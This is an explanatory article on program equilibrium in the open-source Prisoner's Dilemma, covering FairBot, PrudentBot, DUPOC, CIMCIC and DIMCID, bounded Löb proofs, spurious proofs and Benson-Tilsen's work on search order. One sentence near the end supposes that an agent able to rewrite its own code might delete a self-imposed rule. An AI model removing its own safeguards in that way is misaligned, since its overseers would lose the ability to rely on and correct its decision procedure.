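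2. DUPOC looks for a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. The sentence is true, but only because CupodTrollBot's search failed. DUPOC therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that another search of k symbols fails.
3. If that proof fits into the budget, DUPOC cooperates and the outcome (DUPOC, CupodTrollBot) is (C, C), which pays 2 each.
4. If it doesn't fit, DUPOC defects and the outcome is (D, C). DUPOC gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets −1.

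In step 2, DUPOC has to prove that PA has no short proof that DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are the same program. PA does have a short proof that they are different, but that isn't enough. If PA were inconsistent, it would also prove that they are the same, and CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. So to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DUPOC has to show that PA has no proof of a contradiction in roughly k symbols. FairBot fails to cooperate with ConsistencyBot for a similar reason, but the proof FairBot needs doesn't exist, while the one DUPOC needs exists but may be too long.

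The difficulty would disappear if CupodTrollBot compared the source codes directly. A single proof in PA shows that DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) differ for every k, so for large k DUPOC would find a proof that the direct version cooperates. For large k the two versions make the same move against every opponent, yet DUPOC may cooperate only with the direct one.

Giving DUPOC alone a much larger budget would also solve the problem, because an exhaustive check of CupodTrollBot's search would then fit within that budget. A program without a budget can instead switch to a stronger proof system, as PrudentBot does when it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. In Duclaux and colleagues' matches, all the programs use the same proof system and the same budget.

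DUPOC(k) may also have to prove that its own search fails. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) has to prove that its search against DefectBot fails. The outcome is again (C, C) if that proof fits within the length limit and (D, C) if it doesn't, even though DBot contains no proof search.

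### How long is a proof of consistency?

Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving the single statement that Con(n) holds for every n, but PA can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking the finitely many proofs of at most n symbols. The outcomes of DUPOC's matches depend on how short a proof of Con(n) can be.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC(k) finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then about k symbols are enough to prove that there is no contradiction of length about k. The two lengths differ from k by amounts that grow only like log k or its square. As far as they know, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

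They cite Friedman (unpublished work, 1979) and Pudlák (1986) for the result that any proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-grounded FairBot's coin toss. If it were ½, ruling out contradictions of up to a million symbols would take at least 1,000 symbols. The bound therefore excludes very short proofs of Con(n) but leaves open whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

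Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy, and determined the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem, and all involve either DUPOC or CIMCIC, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies the opponent's.

One of the nine is CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), which Critch and colleagues had posed as an open problem. They could rule out only (D, C), since CUPOD never exploits anyone. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the rest to two questions about proof length:

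- If CIMCIC proves within k symbols that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, the outcome is (C, C).
- If it doesn't, but CUPOD proves within k symbols that CIMCIC defects, the outcome is (D, D).
- If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates, CIMCIC defects, and CUPOD gets −1.

In their tables, Duclaux and colleagues fill in all nine pairings as if the required proofs exceed the search budget. They state that this is a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it. If proofs of Con(n) need substantially more than n symbols, the convention is correct for large k. If about n symbols are enough, the nine pairings might still not change, because a proof even a few symbols over the budget is too long for the search to find.

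### Checking the results by computer

It is easy to make mistakes when counting symbols through several layers of self-reference, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of these results in Lean. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's small central program, the kernel, checks every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote a proof. For the nine undecided pairings, Lean has checked only how the outcome depends on the length of the missing proof.

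About 96,000 of the lines prove the degree-16 bound on the length of a proof that checks another proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger bound in one sentence.

The kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the risk of a mismatch by basing everything on ten definitions, including those of proof length and what a program plays. A sceptical reader can inspect these ten and the theorem statements instead of all 159,000 lines. The team also uses an existing Lean library for the basic logic.

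### Is simulation cheaper than proof?

Duclaux and colleagues describe DUPOC's search as finite but computationally impractical, and they prove what it would find without running it. ε-grounded FairBot, by contrast, is easy to run. According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld argues that simulating an opponent takes less computation than proving something about it.

He is clearly right about the search that Critch and colleagues actually write out. Their code tries strings in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters. There are about 10²⁰ strings of up to 10 characters, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Ten characters aren't even enough to prove that DefectBot defects. By contrast, ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 takes about 20 runs on average to finish a match against its copy.

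Critch and colleagues accept that alphabetical search is very inefficient, but reply that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If the first string that both DUPOCs try happens to be the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues think a program could start with hypotheses that would cut short the regress of each program reasoning about the other, and that proof could then take less computation than simulation. They conjecture that two DUPOCs written in an existing theorem-proving language, with a sensible search method, could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate.

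The reply works best when the programmers know in advance which opponent to expect, because a stored proof is about particular programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between search speed and how much the two implementations may differ. A DUPOC that was fast only against opponents covered by its stored proofs would have much the same weakness as a CliqueBot with a list of approved programs.

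Reordering the search also doesn't shorten a search that fails. Against DefectBot, DUPOC has to try every string in its budget before it defects, whatever the order. A program could often stop sooner by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects, since a sound system can't prove both cooperation and defection. But if neither has a short proof, the program still has to search the whole budget.

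Simulation can also require a lot of computation. No computer could finish simulating an opponent that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then returns C, but a short proof shows what it will do. When ε-grounded FairBot simulates DUPOC(k), it has to carry out DUPOC's entire proof search, so simulation takes little computation only when running the opponent does.

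## Should a conditional cooperator exploit a program that always cooperates?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point while still cooperating with FairBot and with copies of itself. People disagree about whether a player should want that point, and a player that takes it does worse in some other matches.

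### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

Ken Binmore, the economist whose suggestion Howard had followed, wrote in 1987 that rational behaviour should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He also thought that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. CooperateBot is bad play in the sense that no program equilibrium contains it. The other player's best reply is a program that defects against it, and the player with CooperateBot would then do better to switch to DefectBot.

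Barasz and colleagues illustrate the point with a cold virus. Someone with a cold has to decide whether to go out, and would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make its host ill enough to need hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Cooperating with it would mean going out and infecting one's friends, which hardly anyone would feel obliged to do.

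They admit that the example is facetious, but they take the underlying problem seriously. It isn't always obvious which things in the world are agents, and almost anything can count as a CooperateBot in a suitably chosen dilemma. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author, made the same argument when he announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2013. He wrote that a natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and he saw no reason to make concessions to rocks for not falling on you. Another argument is that tolerating CooperateBots in a population helps defectors survive by exploiting them.

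The argument applies only to things that don't respond. Barasz and colleagues think one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

### The case for leaving it alone

Barasz and colleagues consider the objection that exploiting a program that trusts you is unfair, and reply that it is too tempting to think of programs as people. CooperateBot always returns C, which doesn't involve trusting anyone.

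The person who submitted CooperateBot loses out, however, and a player may care about that. LaVictoire answers that the game is then no longer a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player values each point the other player gets as much as w of their own points. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers the player's score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, so it is worthwhile if w is above 1/3. But this is true whatever the other player does, so the same player should also cooperate with DefectBot. Concern for the other player therefore doesn't justify FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. A wish to reward cooperation would justify it, but the standard payoffs don't include that either.

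There is a more serious objection to exploiting CooperateBot, even with the payoffs as they are. Players choose their programs before they know which opponent they will face, and any opponent can read the code and work out how a program treats CooperateBot. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. It therefore cooperates with FairBot, and both get 2, but it defects against a program that exploits CooperateBot, and both get 0 if that program is unexploitable.

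A player who switches from FairBot to a program that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 point against CooperateBot and loses 2 against TitForTatBot. If the two programs do equally well against all other opponents, the switch raises the player's expected score only when the opponent is more than twice as likely to be CooperateBot as TitForTatBot.

The punishment also reduces the payoff of the player who submitted TitForTatBot from 2 to 0. When TitForTatBot meets PrudentBot, either player could have earned 2 by submitting FairBot instead, but nothing in the game determines which of them should switch.

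### How PrudentBot works

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The first condition is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound. The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it is playing. A program that cooperates even with DefectBot will probably cooperate with anyone, so PrudentBot defects against it.

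Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition holds. The second fails because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1, if sound, can't prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the outcome is (D, C), which earns it 3.

**Against DefectBot**, the first condition fails and the outcome is (D, D).

**Against FairBot**, PrudentBot's second condition holds because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that the second condition holds. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. The argument for two FairBots then applies, and the outcome is (C, C).

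**Against its own copy**, PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot:

1. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with it.
2. PA proves that DefectBot defects, simply from its code.
3. If PA proved both, it would be inconsistent, and the extra axiom of PA+1 rules this out.
4. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

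The second condition holds for both copies, and they cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots.

The second search uses PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, or that PrudentBot does (see step 3). A PrudentBot that used PA for both searches would still exploit CooperateBot, but it would defect against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

The second search can use a system much stronger than PA+1. As Barasz and colleagues point out, this lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without any loss of safety, since the first condition alone protects it. Suppose another PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its first search and PA+2 for its second. To prove that this program defects against DefectBot, a system has to prove that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't do. The original PrudentBot therefore defects against it, but a PrudentBot with PA+100 for its second search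 would cooperate. In general, two PrudentBots cooperate if each one's second search uses a system that proves the consistency of the system used in the other's first search.

A forum commenter, transhumanist atom understander, describes the same limitation with a newer program. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but not that the newer program does. No fixed level is high enough for every opponent, since some WaitFairBot will always require a higher one.

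PrudentBot also misses some opponents that it could exploit. Consider a program that defects if its opponent's source code is identical to DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. PrudentBot proves that this program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. These are PrudentBot's two conditions for cooperating, so both programs cooperate, although PrudentBot could have earned 3 by defecting. How an opponent treats DefectBot is only indirect evidence of how it would respond if PrudentBot defected.

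### Why PrudentBot consults a third program

It seems clumsy for PrudentBot to ask about DefectBot when its opponent is someone else. Barasz and colleagues thought so too, and asked whether a modal agent could manage without consulting any other program. They proved that it can't:

**If a modal agent X consults no third program, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.**

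Because X consults no third program, its formula φ contains only the letter p, which stands for "the opponent cooperates with X".

1. By assumption, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. This is the proof that FairBot looks for, so FairBot cooperates with X.
2. PA can check the proof that FairBot finds. It therefore proves "FairBot cooperates with X".
3. PA also proves "CooperateBot cooperates with X", from CooperateBot's code.
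4. PA has now proved both sentences, so it proves that they are equivalent. Replacing one with the other inside φ makes no difference to whether φ holds.
5. PA therefore proves that X cooperates with FairBot if and only if it cooperates with CooperateBot. By assumption it proves the first half, so it also proves the second.

FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with X, so X cannot tell them apart if it considers only its own match. They differ in how they play against other programs, such as DefectBot.

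FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. So a modal agent that consults no third program and exploits CooperateBot can't get FairBot to cooperate.

The theorem doesn't cover programs that compare text. A player could add one line to FairBot that makes it defect if the opponent's source code is identical to CooperateBot's. The new program exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot, because PA can prove that the exception doesn't apply to FairBot. But like CliqueBot, it relies on an exact text match, so adding a comment to CooperateBot's source code would make the new program cooperate with it again.

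### Using two proof systems instead

The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that exploits CooperateBot and considers only the match it is playing. The post objects that PrudentBot has to evaluate a hypothetical match in which DefectBot's code has replaced its own. An opponent running on a real computer might detect something odd about that situation and behave differently.

The proposed agent, which the post leaves unnamed, uses a weak proof system W and a strong one S:

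```
TwoSystemBot(opponent):
    if W proves "opponent(TwoSystemBot) = C":
        return D
    else if S proves "opponent(TwoSystemBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If even the weak system W can prove that the opponent cooperates, that cooperation is probably unconditional. The post suggests PA for W and PA+1 for the strong system S. TwoSystemBot cannot be exploited if S is sound, and it earns 3 against CooperateBot because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates.

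It also cooperates with its own copy:

1. Each copy cooperates only if its search in PA fails. A failed search means that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything.
2. If PA proved that a copy cooperates, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent. PA+1 can follow this reasoning, so it proves that both searches in PA fail.
3. Only the searches in PA+1 remain. Each copy now cooperates if PA+1 proves that the other does, just like two FairBots that use PA+1, and Löb's theorem gives (C, C).

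FairBot is a different matter. TwoSystemBot is a modal agent that consults no third program and defects against CooperateBot, so by Barasz and colleagues' theorem the ordinary FairBot defects against it. *Yet More Modal Combat* claims cooperation only with some FairBots, those with a strong enough proof system. But if the searches have no length limit, a stronger system doesn't help:

1. Suppose that a FairBot with some sound proof system cooperates with TwoSystemBot. It must have found a proof that TwoSystemBot cooperates with it.
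2. Checking a finished proof is a finite computation, which even a weak system can reproduce. So W proves that this FairBot cooperates.
3. TwoSystemBot finds the proof in W and defects. FairBot's system has then proved something false, which contradicts its soundness.

Every such FairBot therefore defects, and so does TwoSystemBot. PrudentBot has the same problem, because its cooperation also depends entirely on finding proofs. Two copies of TwoSystemBot avoid the problem because each one's cooperation depends partly on a search failing, which W can't verify.

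The post also suggests using a short search and a much longer one in the same system. This version can cooperate with DUPOC(k), because the proof that DUPOC finds may be too long to check within the short search. But DUPOC first has to prove that the short search fails. If DUPOC's budget is too small for that, both programs defect. The design therefore risks defecting against weaker provers that would otherwise have cooperated.

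### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, a player can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X can't get more than 0 against this opponent, while another program that defects gets 3.

That opponent has to recognise X's text, which a modal agent can't do. But modal agents can still reward and punish behaviour, as TrollBot does:

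```
TrollBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(DefectBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, and both get 2. FairBot and PrudentBot protect themselves from DefectBot by defecting against it, so TrollBot defects against them and they get 0.

The same trick works for any difference in behaviour. Suppose modal agent X cooperates with some modal agent V, while modal agent Y defects against V. A third agent can search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with V, and cooperate if it finds one. With a strong enough proof system, this agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. If it searched instead for a proof that its opponent defects against V, it would favour Y.

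Any sensible definition of the best modal agent has to allow for opponents that punish an agent for playing well against a different opponent. JustBot is another obstacle, because no modal agent can both exploit JustBot and cooperate with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a useful definition of optimality exists.

They nevertheless consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents that a player could expect to meet. Some of these ignore their opponent and others respond to predictions about it. TrollBot is not among them, because nobody trying to win would submit it. TitForTatBot is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It applies the same kind of test as TrollBot, with CooperateBot in place of DefectBot, but it is reasonable to submit because it defects against DefectBot and cooperates with FairBot.

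### The cost of a second proof

A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement noted that a complicated program is harder for others to trust. An opponent that tries short proofs first will take longer to find a proof about it, and may give up before finding one. Another commenter suggested that a program could include the proof at the start of its source code. This would save the opponent the search, but wouldn't help if the proof were longer than the opponent's budget allowed.

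Even without limits on proof length, PrudentBot's extra condition makes its action against CooperateBot harder to prove than FairBot's. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against it requires PA+2. PrudentBot would cooperate if PA+1 proved the false sentence that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. A system can rule this out only if it proves that PA+1 is consistent.

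With a proof budget, the extra condition can prevent PrudentBot from cooperating with the programs it was designed to cooperate with. Critch and colleagues asked for a bounded PrudentBot, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same budget of k symbols for both proofs. To show that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, it has to prove within k symbols that the copy will find no proof, within the same limit, that DefectBot cooperates. Whether such a short proof exists depends on the bounded consistency problem.

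If the proof fits, the two copies cooperate and get 2 each; otherwise they both defect and get 0. PrudentBot(k) has the same difficulty with DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k), although each of these cooperates with its own copy for all large k. So the second condition gains 1 point against CooperateBot and may lose 2 against each of these conditional cooperators.

The table compares PrudentBot(k) with DUPOC(k) for large k, using the outcomes Duclaux and colleagues report for their library of eight programs. Where two numbers appear, the first applies if the proofs that depend on the consistency problem are all too long, and the second applies if they are all short enough.

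| Opponent | DUPOC(k) earns | PrudentBot(k) earns |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 |
| DBot | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| OBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 or 2 | 3 or 2 |
| DUPOC(k) | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| CUPOD(k) | 3 | 3 or 0 |
| Total | 15 or 13 | 12 or 10 |

PrudentBot scores 3 points less than DUPOC in either case. It gains a point against CooperateBot, but loses 2 against TitForTatBot and either 2 against DUPOC or 3 against CUPOD. It is certain to score 3 against DBot, which fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would do better in a library with more CooperateBots and fewer programs like TitForTatBot.

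PrudentBot could instead use a much larger budget K for its second proof, just as the original uses a stronger proof system. Listing every candidate of up to k symbols would then be an acceptable proof that the copy's search fails. This leaves one difficulty. To prove that its copy cooperates, PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that the copy's second search succeeds, and it can't write out a proof of length K in that space. But it can prove that such a proof exists by considering two cases:

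1. If there is no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, the exhaustive list shows this, and it fits into K symbols.
2. If there is one, it contradicts DefectBot's code. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the sentence that the second search is looking for, and the derivation again fits into K symbols.

The second search succeeds in both cases, so PrudentBot doesn't have to determine which of them is true. This argument has almost the same length for every k, so it fits into k symbols once k is large enough, and two copies with these budgets cooperate. However, K must be very large. With k = 1,000 and an alphabet of 100 characters, the exhaustive list has to cover about 10²⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

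## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own output?

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. An agent that wants the highest payoff might instead try to prove what it gets if it cooperates and what it gets if it defects. This causes a problem because, in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true. For an agent that is going to defect, "if I cooperate, I get 2" is therefore true, but so are "if I cooperate, I get −1" and "if I cooperate, I get a million".

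An agent that acts on what it proves can be misled by its own proofs. For example, it might prove "if I cooperate, I get −1" and defect as a result. The proof is spurious if the sentence is true only because the agent defected, which makes the "if" condition false. Every step in the proof is valid, but cooperating might have earned the agent 2.

Traditional models of rational choice avoid this problem by keeping the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such an agent as knowing how its environment responds to each action and never having to reason about itself. It can work out the result of each action as if putting numbers into a formula. A program in an open-source game can't separate itself from its environment so neatly, because its opponent's move may depend on the program's source code.

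### Five dollars or ten

The standard example has no opponent at all. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes.

```
Chooser:
    if Peano Arithmetic proves
       "if Chooser takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0":
        take 5
    else if Peano Arithmetic proves
       "if Chooser takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 10":
        take 10
    else:
        take 10
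```

Chooser takes $10 unless it has a proof that $5 is better. Its first search finds such a proof, even though $10 is better. Let X be the sentence that the first search tries to prove.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Chooser's first search finds it, and Chooser takes 5.
2. Chooser then gets 5, so the first half of X is true. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can establish this by reading the code, which means that it proves □X → X.
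4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Chooser finds the proof and takes $5. PA hasn't proved anything false. It also proves the sentence in the second search, which follows from the payment rule. Together the two sentences imply that taking $10 would pay both $0 and $10, so PA can correctly prove that Chooser doesn't take $10.

If Chooser runs the two searches in the opposite order, it takes $10. It finds the ordinary proof first and never looks for the spurious one. Step 1 of the argument fails because a proof of X would no longer lead Chooser to take $5.

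Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs were a problem for formal models of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory designed for situations where the environment may depend on what the agent decides. Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it, 2012) worked out an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from a separate program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

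The separate program searches all proofs for one showing that taking $5 pays 5 and doing anything else pays at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes $5 and the statement is true, so Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists. Slepnev concludes that checking proofs for validity doesn't protect an agent, because valid arguments can lead it to choose any action.

A spurious proof can mislead an agent even if the supplier of the proofs isn't malicious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* also considers an environment that runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The ordinary proof that $10 is better is then longer, because it has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof can ignore the calculation, because it only has to cover the case in which the agent takes $5. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore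 find the spurious one first. If the calculation led to a payment of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would make the agent choose correctly, though for a bad reason.

### Which search orders are dangerous?

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order affects a slightly different agent. For each action, this agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. An oracle tells it whether any given sentence has a proof, so its searches always end.

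For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. PA always proves the true one. If PA also proves a different payoff for the same action, it proves that the agent doesn't take that action. It then proves every payoff on the list for that action, so the agent records the first one.

Suppose the agent tries 0 first for taking $10 and 5 first for taking $5.

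1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take $10. PA then also proves "if I take $10, I get 0", and the agent records 0 for that action.
2. It records 5 for taking $5. Since 5 is more than 0, it doesn't take $10.
3. PA can follow this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, it proves that the agent doesn't take $10.

The agent takes $5. In general, it makes this mistake when the first payoff it tries for $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for $5. The table is for an agent that takes $10 if the recorded payoffs are equal.

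| First payoff tried for taking $5 | First payoff tried for taking $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the third row, even the rule for ties matters: an agent that settled ties in favour of $5 would take $5.

The argument works only if PA can prove which sentence the agent will find first. Knowing that a proof exists isn't enough, because the agent may find another proof before it. If a proof's existence were always enough, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it can be dangerous for an agent to know its own search order.

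### DIMCID, a cautious program that always defects

Critch and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma with two programs. One is DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), which they designed to defect against opponents that would exploit it.

```
DIMCID(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
       "if DIMCID(k)(opponent) = C, then opponent(DIMCID(k)) = D":
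        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for large k, the outcome of DIMCID(k) against CooperateBot is not (C, C). Critch and colleagues had set this match and the one against DefectBot as an easy exercise, and gave the answers as (C, C) and (D, D). The first answer looks obvious because CooperateBot never defects. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects against this opponent" and q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID(k)".

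1. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q". This is the same as "p or q".
2. Suppose p has a proof of somewhat fewer than k symbols. Adding "or q" takes only a few more, so "p or q" has a proof that fits the budget.
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, which makes p true.
4. The proof system can establish steps 2 and 3 from the code. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p has a short enough proof once k is large. DIMCID therefore finds a proof of "p or q" and defects.

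The argument never uses q, so it holds whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot the outcome is (D, C), so DIMCID, which was meant to guard against exploitation, gets 3 and its harmless opponent gets −1. The conditional that DIMCID proves is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate.

The theorem gives a separate threshold for each opponent rather than one budget that works for all. If someone pads CooperateBot until its name is longer than k symbols, DIMCID(k) can't prove anything about it and cooperates. A larger budget would let DIMCID find the spurious proof and defect.

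The result also determines the outcome of DUPOC(k) against DIMCID(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects for large k, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so both defect.

### CIMCIC, whose spurious proofs refute themselves

The other program is CIMCIC, "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation".

```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
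       "if CIMCIC(k)(opponent) = C, then opponent(CIMCIC(k)) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CIMCIC also reasons about what follows if it cooperates, but it doesn't fail in the same way. Suppose there were a proof, of somewhat fewer than k symbols, that CIMCIC defects. The first half of its conditional would then be provably false, and a few more symbols would complete a proof of the whole conditional. CIMCIC would find that proof and cooperate. The original proof would then have established something false, which can't happen in a sound system. So no proof that short exists, even when CIMCIC does defect.

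Its match against DefectBot shows how this works.

1. Suppose CIMCIC finds a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates". It then cooperates.
2. By soundness the conditional is true, and its first half is now true as well. So DefectBot cooperates.
3. DefectBot never cooperates, so there was no such proof. CIMCIC's search fails at every budget, and the outcome is (D, D).

The same argument applies to any opponent that defects, so CIMCIC is unexploitable.

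Against DefectBot, CIMCIC can't prove the conditional "if CIMCIC cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates", even though it is true because CIMCIC doesn't cooperate. Since DefectBot defects, the conditional amounts to "CIMCIC defects". CIMCIC defects exactly when it finds no proof of the conditional, so the conditional is equivalent to the statement that CIMCIC has no proof of it. If there is no limit on proof length, this is Gödel's own example in another form.

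DIMCID defects when it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects." Its defection makes that statement true whatever the opponent does, because the "if" part is false. CIMCIC cooperates when it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates," so the opponent must also cooperate for the statement to be true.

When CIMCIC plays an exact copy of itself, the two halves of the conditional it must prove are the same sentence, and "if p, then p" is easy to prove. This resolves the apparent deadlock that Critch and colleagues describe, in which each CIMCIC waits to learn that its own cooperation would bring about the other's. The proof needs Löb's theorem when the opponent is DUPOC, which requires a proof that CIMCIC cooperates. The table gives the outcomes for large k, with DIMCID's or CIMCIC's action first.

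| Opponent | DIMCID(k) | CIMCIC(k) |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | (C, C) |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| Its own copy | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| DUPOC(k) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CUPOD(k) | (D, D) | undecided |

Duclaux and colleagues also study DIMDID, which swaps the two actions in CIMCIC, so it defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as Critch and colleagues had expected DIMCID to do. A short proof that DIMDID cooperates would make it defect, so here too the spurious proof would refute itself. But DIMDID is exploitable because it cooperates whenever its proof search fails. Against CIMCIC, it cooperates while CIMCIC defects, so DIMDID gets −1.

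### Acting against any proof of one's own action

CIMCIC is protected because a proof of its own defection would make it cooperate. Years earlier, in 2011, Vladimir Nesov had proposed a general rule that works in the same way for any number of actions. It is known as "playing chicken with the universe". The rule appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), whose agent works as follows:

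1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, it takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

If PA is sound, the first step should never trigger, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't take $10, the agent would take $10 and the proven statement would be false. The first step also rules out the spurious proof. PA proves "if I take $10, I get 10" from the payment rule. If it also proved "if I take $10, I get 0", it could conclude that the agent doesn't take $10, which a sound PA can't prove. So the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes $10.

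When two copies of this agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, PA proves that they make the same move. It therefore also proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 0, so both copies cooperate. In the comments under his post, Slepnev calls this case trivial. He expects the case of agents with different programs to be moderately difficult, and he has no idea how to handle players with different payoffs. In such games, some action may have no provable payoff, and then step 2 fails.

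The agent also needs an oracle to determine whether a sentence has a proof. Without one, it might search forever in its first step. An earlier model limited proof length instead, but Slepnev objects that nothing in the problem itself determines what the limit should be.

Benson-Tilsen shows that a suitable search order has the same effect as playing chicken. For each action, the agent first looks for a proof that it pays the highest possible amount, say 100. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take $10, it would also prove that taking $10 pays 100. The agent would record 100 and choose among the actions with that false record, so it would take an action that PA had proved it doesn't take. A sound system therefore never proves that the agent doesn't take $10. Benson-Tilsen also shows that starting with the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever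 the true payoffs are.

This approach still needs the oracle, and the agent has to know the highest possible payoff. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfying that an agent should deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and notes that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule is harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because an agent made to take any action to which it assigns probability 0 may still give that action an infinitely small probability.

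Commenters under Slepnev's post suggested two other repairs. The first was to reject a conditional if its shortest proof shows that its first half is false. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. The second was to suppose that each agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that every action remains possible. Slepnev replied that the copies would need to make the same random choices, which isn't realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

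### The troll under the bridge

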